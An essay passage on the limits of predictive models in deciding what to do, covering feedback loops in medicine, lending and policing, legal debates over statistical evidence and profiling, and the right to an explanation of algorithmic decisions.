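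A model may therefore contain causal structure that no one has stated, so the lack of an explanation does not show that this structure is missing. Accurate prediction does not show that it is present either, since the network that fitted ellipses was more accurate. People can get better evidence by changing the conditions in a known way and checking whether the predictions still hold, even if they cannot explain the model.

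## When a prediction is used to decide what to do

New scanners or a redesigned search page can make a good prediction unreliable. The people who use a prediction can also make it unreliable, because some decisions based on it can change the outcome it predicted.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision needs only a forecast, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The dance is worth paying for only if it makes rain more likely, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether it does.

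Most real decisions are a mixture. If $X_0$ is the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff, then changing the decision slightly changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0, Y)}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct benefit of the decision, such as staying dry. Its size depends on $Y$, so estimating it requires a prediction. The term after the plus sign contains $\partial Y/\partial X_0$, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that effect requires causal knowledge. The effect is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change whether it rains, but the decision to hold a rain dance depends entirely on it.

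Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement among older Americans as a practical example. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Of 98,090 patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. A model trained on two thirds of them, using 3,305 variables from their earlier insurance claims, ranked the rest by risk. In the riskiest 1%, 43.5% died in that period according to the paper's table, though its text gives 56%. Offering the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

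A hospital can use these predictions without knowing why the patients die, but only because it already knows roughly what the operation does. Recognising the decision as an umbrella problem took that kind of causal knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may cause them, and they assumed that it causes none later. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found that these patients had received no more treatment for joint pain than others had.

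### Pneumonia and asthma

Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital looks like another umbrella problem. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

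A less accurate program, whose rules people could read, learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but those the researchers asked thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

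The rule was therefore accurate but dangerous to act on, because a hospital that followed it would send asthmatic patients home and take away the care that made the prediction true. The records contained the death rate of asthmatic patients under the usual care, but the hospital needed their death rate if it sent them home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)). Testing on held-back patients couldn't reveal the difference, because those with asthma had been in intensive care too.

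The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using them because the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also got especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model also wrongly treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

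Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and the opaque methods they compared it with, and it again contained the asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had spotted these two patterns in the 1990s, and the researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care.

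Caruana (2022) notes in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model is good as it stands for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. The insurer wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, and the asthma pattern helps with that. Removing the pattern would make the model less accurate on held-out patients. The data also don't show what should replace it, because hospitals seldom sent asthmatic patients home. Setting the asthma weight to zero would treat these patients as average, which is still too optimistic if asthma raises the risk.

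### When harm improves the record

If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and somebody might have noticed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse possibility, in which a model harms patients and its record of accuracy improves as a result.

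"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" describes a hospital that has so far treated either all its patients or none of them, then introduces a model and treats only those whose predicted value exceeds a threshold. It calls the model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it, and harmful if outcomes get worse for some group of patients.

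Their example is radiotherapy for patients in the last stage of cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours:

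| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast tumours, alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | about 0.60 | 0.70 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors whom the model predicted would survive, and specificity is the share of deaths it predicted. When the hospital treated everyone, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.604. Under the new policy, both shares are 70 out of 100, so the AUC rises to 0.7. Twenty more patients die, all with fast tumours, and the model predicted that such patients would die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore count the model a success.

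This result doesn't depend on unusual numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that whenever the treatment harms neither group and the hospital gives it to the group with the better outlook, the AUC can't fall. If everyone used to get the treatment, the group that loses it will do no better and may do worse. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on the old records, so a better validation study would give no protection. Doctors do use predictions this way. For example, prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

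A helpful model can also look like a failure. Suppose a model separates patients into two equally large groups, one in which 30% would have a heart attack and one in which 10% would, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its rate to 10%. The model's AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.5, no better than chance, because both groups now have the same rate. If a hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, doctors would no longer use it to decide who gets the drug, and the heart attacks it had helped prevent would return.

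Hospitals can also check calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of survival, 70% survive. The radiotherapy model was calibrated before the hospital used it, but afterwards only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, instead of the predicted 50%. A calibration check would detect this drop, but it would also flag a model that improved survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to survival.

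Their proof covers a model that uses a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. If a model uses more facts, the policy might help some patients and harm others with the same predicted risk. Those effects could cancel out, so good calibration wouldn't rule out an effect. Poor calibration can also have more than one cause. If fewer patients survive than predicted, the policy may have done harm, or the hospital may have admitted sicker patients that year.

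### Retraining on the consequences

When a model loses its calibration, developers usually retrain it on newer data. The retrained radiotherapy model would give patients with fast tumours a 30% chance of survival. It would be calibrated again, and under its own rule the hospital would have even more reason to leave these patients untreated.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, treats this as a distribution shift that the model's own deployment causes. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$,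 and $\ell$ measures its error on a case $Z$, the quantity to look at is the performative risk,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

Performative risk, unlike a held-back test, measures a model's error on cases that the model helps to bring about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would give the same model.

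Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ, and the same formulas apply to a bank. Suppose the bank lends to two equally large groups, and 70% of one and 30% of the other would default if it treated everyone alike. The bank predicts a default rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}+\theta$ for the risky group and $\tfrac{1}{2}-\theta$ for the safe one, and the interest rates it sets move each group's actual default rate a further $0.2\theta$ in the predicted direction. It starts with $\theta = 0.2$, which matches the old records. Defaults in the risky group then rise to 74%. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, but 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction for the risky group settles at 75%, where the predictions match the actual default rates.

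The most accurate model predicts that 83% of the risky group will default, and about 77% then do. Despite this overestimate, its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because using it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes borrowers easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would choose this model, even though more people in the risky group would default than under the stable one.

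Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and that it can fail to settle otherwise. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts generally can't come true once people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes respond. But calibrated predictions may be worthless. If depositors trusted a forecaster so much that banks failed exactly as often as forecast, giving every bank a 0% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated, because none would fail. Giving every bank a 50% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, but half the banks would fail and the forecast wouldn't help anyone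 tell which ones.

### Profiles that produce their own evidence

Profiling can create a similar loop. Custers (2018), in *Profiling as inferred data*, points out that companies reuse profiles as data for further profiles. An insurer might set premiums using customers' incomes and also credit scores that another company calculated partly from those incomes. Custers warns that such reuse can amplify errors and lead to self-fulfilling prophecies. Counting income twice doesn't necessarily cause these problems, because a program that fits premiums to actual claims can give each item less weight if the two overlap. A loop forms when the profile's consequences become evidence for it, for instance when a customer with a low score pays more for insurance, has less money left, pays a bill late and gets a lower score.

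Bank X had most of the conditions for a feedback loop, because its analysts could see a risk score based on past reports while they judged new alerts. If the bank later recalculated the score from their judgements, customers in high-scoring postcodes would look riskier still, even if they laundered no more money than other customers.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. Suppose visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would visit B on 52% of days. Instead, the share of black balls approaches 100%, and the officer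 ends up in B almost every day. If the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, and the split that results depends largely on luck in the first few weeks.

The loop arises because the urn counts crimes but not visits. Police also record crimes that residents report, and those reports come in wherever the officer is. If they reflect the true crime rates and have the same weight as the officer's own finds, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the visits, which is nearly right. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, B gets 62%. A serious runaway is therefore most likely for offences that victims seldom report. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated such a case in 2016, using drug crime in Oakland and the policing software PredPol. The software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods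 regardless of the estimated level of drug use.

Residents' reports can also mislead. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the software found fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to go to the police. Their own simulation covered 300 days in Baltimore and compared predictive software with the older practice of sending officers to places with the most recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some runs the extra officers went to mostly White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies of other cities had found. The feedback loop is a real danger, as critics of the software say, but it would remain if the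 police returned to the older practice.

Outside simulations, it is hard to tell a feedback loop from a good prediction. Chicago's police kept a list of people whom an algorithm had rated likely to be involved in a shooting. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting but, contrary to the department's claim, no more likely to be the victim of one. The algorithm may have been good at identifying future shooters, or the police may have looked first at people on the list whenever somebody was shot.

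### More arrests and more crime

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that profiling can increase crime even if the profile is accurate. Police who watch one group more closely must watch everyone else less. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the argument, people outside the profiled group notice that they are less likely to be caught, and some of them offend more. If the profiled group hardly reacts to the extra attention, total crime can rise.

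Suppose police can stop 100,000 people a year in a population of one million, and a stop always catches a person who has committed a certain offence. In one group of 100,000 people, 10% offend, compared with 5% of the other 900,000. The police at first stop both groups at the same rate, then double the rate for the smaller group, whose offending falls to 9.5%. This lowers the larger group's stop rate by a ninth, and its offending rises to 5.1%.

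| | Equal stop rates | Smaller group stopped twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders in the larger group | 45,000 | 45,900 |
| Offenders in the smaller group | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| All offenders | 55,000 | 55,400 |
| Offenders caught | 5,500 | 5,980 |

The police catch more offenders, and stops of the profiled group still succeed almost twice as often as other stops, so every figure they are likely to collect supports the profile, even though crime has increased. Davidovitch and Ben-Haim (2008) note the same combination of more arrests and more offences in *Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities*.

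The result depends on how strongly each group responds, a causal quantity that the profile doesn't contain. In this example the profiled group offends twice as much as the majority, so crime rises only if its response, in percentage terms, is less than half as strong. If doubling the stops had cut its offending by more than 9%, total crime would have fallen. Davidovitch and Ben-Haim consider these responses highly uncertain. Peter Moskos, reviewing the book, found the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice". That seems a fair judgment of the claim that profiling actually increases crime. But police who defend profiling by its hit rate lack the same evidence, because a hit rate doesn't measure whether crime went down.

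### Testing the policy instead of the prediction

Defenders of unexplained predictions have a good reply to most of these objections, which is that a randomised trial can test what happens when people act on a model. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such trials themselves. A hospital system would give the model to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would reveal the harm because 50% of patients would survive with the model and 60% without it, whatever the model's AUC. Nobody would have to explain the pattern, just as nobody has to know how a drug works to test it in a trial.

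Calculations from past records are a weaker substitute. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated that an algorithm could help American judges decide whom to jail before trial, reducing both crime of every kind and the number of Black and Hispanic people in jail. But the records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the estimate depends on filling that gap without bias. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated that algorithms in regulation, justice, medicine and education each brought large benefits at no net cost to the government. They took this as a reason to develop and carefully evaluate more algorithms, not necessarily to expand the ones they had studied.

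Several trials have since measured the effects on patients. In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in Taiwan reported a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which a neural network used heart tracings to score each patient's risk of death. For a randomly chosen half, doctors received a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that half had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true benefit could be close to zero, but the trial provides direct evidence about whether the warnings reduce deaths, which an AUC does not.

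In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening in which an AI system marked suspicious areas and selected images for a second reader. With the system, radiologists found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000 instead of 5.0, and did 44% fewer readings. In 2026 the researchers reported that cancers appearing between screenings, some of which screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the system and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that radiologists missed many more cancers because they did fewer readings.

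A trial shows what a policy did on average, in one place and for a limited time. In the Taiwanese trial, high-risk patients whose doctors got a warning received more intensive care, which is also what had made asthma look harmless. If the hospitals retrained the network on those patients' records, it could learn to rate dangerous heart tracings as fairly safe, and the trial of the old version would provide little evidence about the new one. The Swedish trial does not show whether the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women who had them.

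An average can also hide harm. F. Perry Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested a computer alert for sudden kidney damage on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. The alert used a simple blood-test rule instead of a learned model, but doctors still had to decide how to respond, as they would to a model's prediction. Overall, the alert made no difference. In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, against 8.6% of those without. Chance may explain part of this difference, since these hospitals had only 765 of the patients. But if the alert did contribute to the deaths, another non-teaching hospital would need to know how before using it, and comparing death rates doesn't show that.

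Policing is harder to test. In Los Angeles, researchers randomly chose the days on which an algorithm, rather than human analysts, picked where to patrol. George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, reported in 2015 that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% on average. A later analysis, which Semsar and colleagues describe, found no significant racial difference in arrests between algorithm and analyst days, but didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. The experiment also couldn't detect the effect Harcourt described, because people decide whether to offend by what they expect of the police in general, and they don't know which method the police are using that day. Testing his claim would require randomising whole cities and waiting for people to adjust.

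Somebody also has to decide which policies are safe enough to try. The researchers on the pneumonia project had intended to test their models in a clinical trial, but they ruled out the neural networks because they thought even a trial would be too dangerous. A trial would probably have revealed the problem with asthma, but only after doctors had sent asthmatic patients home and some had died.

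## What is owed to the person who is profiled

A randomised trial can show that a policy based on a model does more good than harm on average, but each decision affects one person. A lender may refuse an applicant who has never missed a payment because people with similar records often do. The lender may be right about the group, and would lose money by ignoring the pattern. That does not settle whether the refusal can be justified to the applicant, who is harmed by a mistake and gets little of the policy's benefit.

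The ethicist Anton Vedder distinguished distributive from non-distributive profiles in a contribution to FIDIS's inventory of profiling practices. A profile is distributive if every member of the group has the property it describes, and non-distributive if the property holds only on average or only in comparison with other groups. For example, a profile that gives a group a 30% chance of dying before the age of 30 is distributive if each member has that chance, but non-distributive if 30% is merely the average.

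Suppose half the people in a postcode have a 50% chance of dying young and the other half have a 10% chance. The average for the postcode is 30%, but nobody in it has that risk. A life insurer that prices each policy at the average charges the healthier half for three times their risk. More data from the same postcode would confirm the average without helping the people being overcharged.

Vedder thought this made privacy law the wrong tool. A distributive profile reveals something about each member of a group, so using it can invade their privacy. A non-distributive profile reveals almost nothing about any particular member, yet that person can lose a job or an insurance policy because of it. In *KDD*, a 1999 article on knowledge discovery in databases, Vedder called this the "deindividualization of the person", meaning that others judge people on a group's characteristics rather than their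 own. Vedder wanted the debate to draw on principles other than privacy, such as fairness and equality. European data protection law has since addressed part of the problem, because it covers a score once a company attaches it to an identifiable person.

The distinction is clear for a property that someone either has or lacks, but less so for a risk. A person's chance of dying young depends on which facts about them the insurer takes into account, which is the reference-class problem again. If the insurer also asks about smoking, the people in a postcode split into two groups, each with its own average and some exceptions. A more detailed model therefore leaves fewer people badly misjudged, but almost every profile from data mining is still non-distributive to some degree.

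### Spectators, taxis and buses

Philosophers of law have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. A civil claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 0.501.

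Cohen thought it manifestly unjust for the spectator to lose. The organisers could sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. But a court that cared only about making the fewest mistakes would have to let them, because ruling against all the spectators wrongs 499 people, while ruling for all of them lets off 501. Many people would still object if only ten spectators had paid, so the problem isn't just that 0.501 is so close to a half.

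Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses a case about taxis to examine what statistical evidence lacks. A taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. She can't see its colour, but six of every ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is therefore 0.6, yet most people are reluctant to make the company pay. They would be much less reluctant if a witness said that the taxi looked red.

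Thomson argues that the witness's evidence has a suitable causal connection with the accident. If the taxi was red, its colour would explain why it looked red to the witness. Evidence can also be a cause of the event, as it might be if Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis neither caused what happened to Mrs Smith nor resulted from it.

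Thomson accepts that causal evidence, such as an eyewitness's testimony, may be wrong more often than a good statistic. She compares a jury that relies on the statistic to a man who believes that his friend will lose a lottery because the friend holds only five of the hundred tickets. He is probably right, but he doesn't know that his friend will lose, and if he is right it is just luck. Thomson thinks it is unjust to impose liability when the verdict would be true only by luck. She wants the jury to believe, with whatever confidence the type of case requires, that some fact guarantees the defendant's guilt.

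Statistics can meet Thomson's demand. If a company's workforce differs greatly in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. At Bank X, a run of large cash deposits could count as individualised evidence because laundering would explain it, but living in a high-scoring postcode would not, because laundering doesn't explain why someone lives there.

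Critics of data mining usually make a different demand. They want to know why a pattern holds in general. But even if researchers discovered why one postcode had more money launderers than another, they wouldn't know whether the same cause had led this customer to launder money.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) proposes an alternative to Thomson's account, based on sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If it had been someone else's bus, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. If the court had relied instead on Blue Bus's 70% share of the buses in the area, it would have blamed Blue Bus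 no matter who owned the bus.

They then deny that the law should care about this for its own sake. They ask readers to choose, for their children, between a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first a kind of fetishism about knowledge, a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. The comparison is a persuasive objection to rejecting an accurate profile simply because it doesn't amount to knowledge.

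In their view, the law should be concerned with incentives. A man outside a stadium is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court will judge him by the proportion of spectators who paid, his own choice makes almost no difference to whether he is punished, so he has little reason to pay. If the court relies on video of the fence, he has a reason to pay, because the video would show him climbing over. Incentives also distinguish good credit data from bad. A score based on repayments encourages people to repay, while one based on postcode gives them no incentive except to move.

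Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that, under either one, an innocent person can be convicted only if someone is at fault. But an honest and careful witness can mistake a stranger for the defendant. If conviction required sensitive evidence, or evidence that guarantees guilt, a court that relied on this witness would have convicted on inadequate evidence. That judgment seems too harsh on the court. This is a problem for anyone who treats either condition as a strict test, but less so for Enoch and colleagues' point about incentives, which concerns the effects of a general rule.

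### What a profile is evidence of

A profile may also answer a different question from the one the court has to decide. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, begin with the usual case for using profiles at trial, which applies Bayes' theorem. Let $G$ stand for guilt, $I$ for innocence and $E$ for the fact that the suspect fits the profile:

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid I)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(I)}$$

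If people with earlier convictions commit 80% of an area's burglaries but make up 1% of its population, an earlier conviction multiplies a suspect's odds of guilt by about 80. If a footprint had already put those odds at even, the earlier conviction would make guilt almost certain. According to figures in an American case from the 1990s, people of Hmong ancestry were involved in 95% of drug-smuggling cases in Minneapolis and made up 6% of its population, a ratio of about 15. Two brothers' Hmong ancestry would have raised their probability of guilt from 50% to 93%. An appeals court overturned their convictions.

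Di Bello and colleagues reply that these figures concern the hypothesis that someone commits a burglary at some time, whereas a trial is about one particular burglary. They divide burglaries into four equally common kinds. In wealthy areas, people with earlier convictions commit 40% of daytime burglaries and 70% of nighttime burglaries. In poor areas, they commit 90% and 95% respectively. The average is about 74%, but if the crime was in a wealthy area by day, the right figure is 40%. Since the figure for the particular kind of crime is usually unknown, they conclude that the profile is not evidence of guilt.

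Their example supports only a weaker conclusion, that the general statistic can exaggerate the strength of the evidence by an unknown amount. Even at 40%, an earlier conviction is 40 times as common among the burglars as in the population, so it is still powerful evidence. It would be worthless only if the figure fell to about 1%, the rate in the population. A simpler danger is that the police found the suspect by going through a list of known burglars. Everyone they considered would then have an earlier conviction, so the conviction couldn't help to single out one of them.

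The distinction is more useful for deciding where profiles belong. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether the person will commit any offence, not a particular one. A profile addresses that kind of question. This may be why people object less to forecasts of risk than to profiles at trial, although a judge can jail someone because of a forecast too.

Courts sometimes refuse to rely on statistics, but *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they commonly accept them when people sue over exposure to harmful substances. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people get a disease, but 25 in every 1,000 who work with a certain chemical do. The chemical then probably caused 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%, but nobody can tell which 15. If courts insisted on evidence about the individual, none of the 25 could win.

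Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that such a refusal can seriously wrong the victims, and that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone. The best-known precedent is a 1980 California ruling on the drug DES, which had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The daughters couldn't show which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

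This solution wouldn't work at the rodeo. If every spectator paid 50.1% of the admission price, the organisers would get what they were owed, but the 499 people who had already paid would have to pay more because others hadn't, and no later case would make up for it. Most people whom a profile misjudges are in the same position as those 499. A creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan because of a bad postcode isn't compensated by some other decision, and the next lender, who uses the same data, may well refuse them too.

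### Why generalisations are hard to avoid

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation by arguing that all judgements about individuals depend on what is usually true of others. A court that believes an eyewitness relies on how often people in similar conditions see correctly, and an employer who interviews a candidate relies on how well people with similar manners and qualifications have done the job. If he is right, we can only choose between better and worse generalisations.

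Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, an article about the book, reports Schauer's view that "decision-making by generalization is the stock in trade of the insurance industry" and that most people accept it. It also reports that pit bulls made up 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. On these figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. Yet almost no pit bulls kill anybody, so a town that bans the breed acts on a non-distributive profile and takes away many harmless pets.

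The ban might be sensible even so, because it takes little from each owner and may save a life. But it is an intervention, and the figure of 250 doesn't show what effect it would have. If some of the danger comes from owners who want a frightening dog and train it to attack, those owners will buy another breed. People, unlike dogs, may also have a complaint about being judged as members of a group, even when the judgement is statistically sound.

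*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) calls that complaint "disarmingly slippery" and sets out four things it could mean. One is that the generalisation is false or inaccurate, but an applicant misjudged by an accurate profile can't make that objection. Another is that the decision-maker ignored other information about the person. This fits the cases above better. It implies that the lender may use the postcode but must also look at the applicant's own repayments, if they are available at a reasonable cost.

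Schauer accepted that some accurate generalisations are still wrong to use. People notice race and sex easily and tend to give them more weight than the evidence supports, and the same groups suffer from one decision after another. American law goes further for such traits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund. Women live longer on average and so draw more from the fund, but the Court held that the employer could not charge an individual woman more for that reason, since many women don't live as long as the average man.

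Starr (2023) says in *Statistical Discrimination* that the Supreme Court has repeatedly and emphatically rejected statistical justifications for discrimination, but that the practice remains pervasive. For instance, some medical diagnostic formulas include the patient's race and make it harder for Black patients to get care than for others with identical symptoms. The legal principle is clearly not that a profile must have a causal explanation, because the difference in life expectancy between men and women has a partly biological explanation, and it still didn't justify charging women more for their pensions.

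### A right to an explanation

If decision-makers may use generalisations, the people concerned can at least ask how they used them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a moral right to such an explanation, based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know which rules an institution applies to them so that they can plan their lives, and how those rules led to a decision so that they can object to a mistake or an injustice.

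One of her examples is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for low-skilled service jobs. The employers used an algorithm that took personality test results into account, and they turned him down. Behm had bipolar disorder, which had not affected his earlier work, and a lawsuit claimed that the tests screened out people with such conditions. An applicant who hears only that he was unsuccessful has no way to suspect any of this.

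Some critics reply that no employer or public office explains human decisions so thoroughly, and that asking more of algorithms is a double standard. Others doubt that lay people could use the explanations, which often take statistical training to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines a kind of explanation that seems to avoid both objections. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Such an explanation is easy to generate, almost anyone can understand it, and the bank doesn't have to know how its model works.

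Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes an explanation might serve. It can help justify using the model at all, which is mostly a job for experts who test the model. It can offer recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. Or it can make a decision contestable by giving the person grounds to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. Those grounds must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but they needn't prove that the decision was wrong.

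Counterfactual explanations are much better for recourse than for contesting a decision, because a decision usually has many of them and the two purposes need different ones. Suppose a company's model rejects a man called Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and it would also have accepted him if he were white. Knowing the first fact helps him decide what to do next, but he needs the second as grounds to challenge the rejection. A program that looks for the smallest change may report only the first, and a company that wants to avoid trouble may prefer that.

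Checking a model for discrimination requires testing traits in combination as well as one at a time. A model might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would require checking 1,023 counterfactuals for each applicant. Even then, the check would miss a model that isn't given race but uses postcode as a proxy for it.

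In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model that is accurate in general may be wrong about one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted it if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so Huang and Grote think he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. His argument is weakened by the fact that thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue. The prediction could therefore be right even if the dietary pattern doesn't apply to him, and an explanation that helps him reject the pattern could lead him to ignore a correct warning.

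A counterfactual is the wrong tool for some errors. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the applicant's debts incorrectly, the quickest way to find the mistake is to show the applicant the record.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own questions to a model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Behm could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Providing this service would cost far more than sending an automatic letter, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. But choosing the questions would put a person in a much better position than receiving only the answer the company selected.

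These explanations all describe the model rather than causes in the world. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan had their income been $5,000 higher, it doesn't follow that the extra money would make them more likely to repay. The counterfactual also doesn't show whether the bank has a good reason to consider income, which is part of what Vredenburgh wants people to be able to ask.

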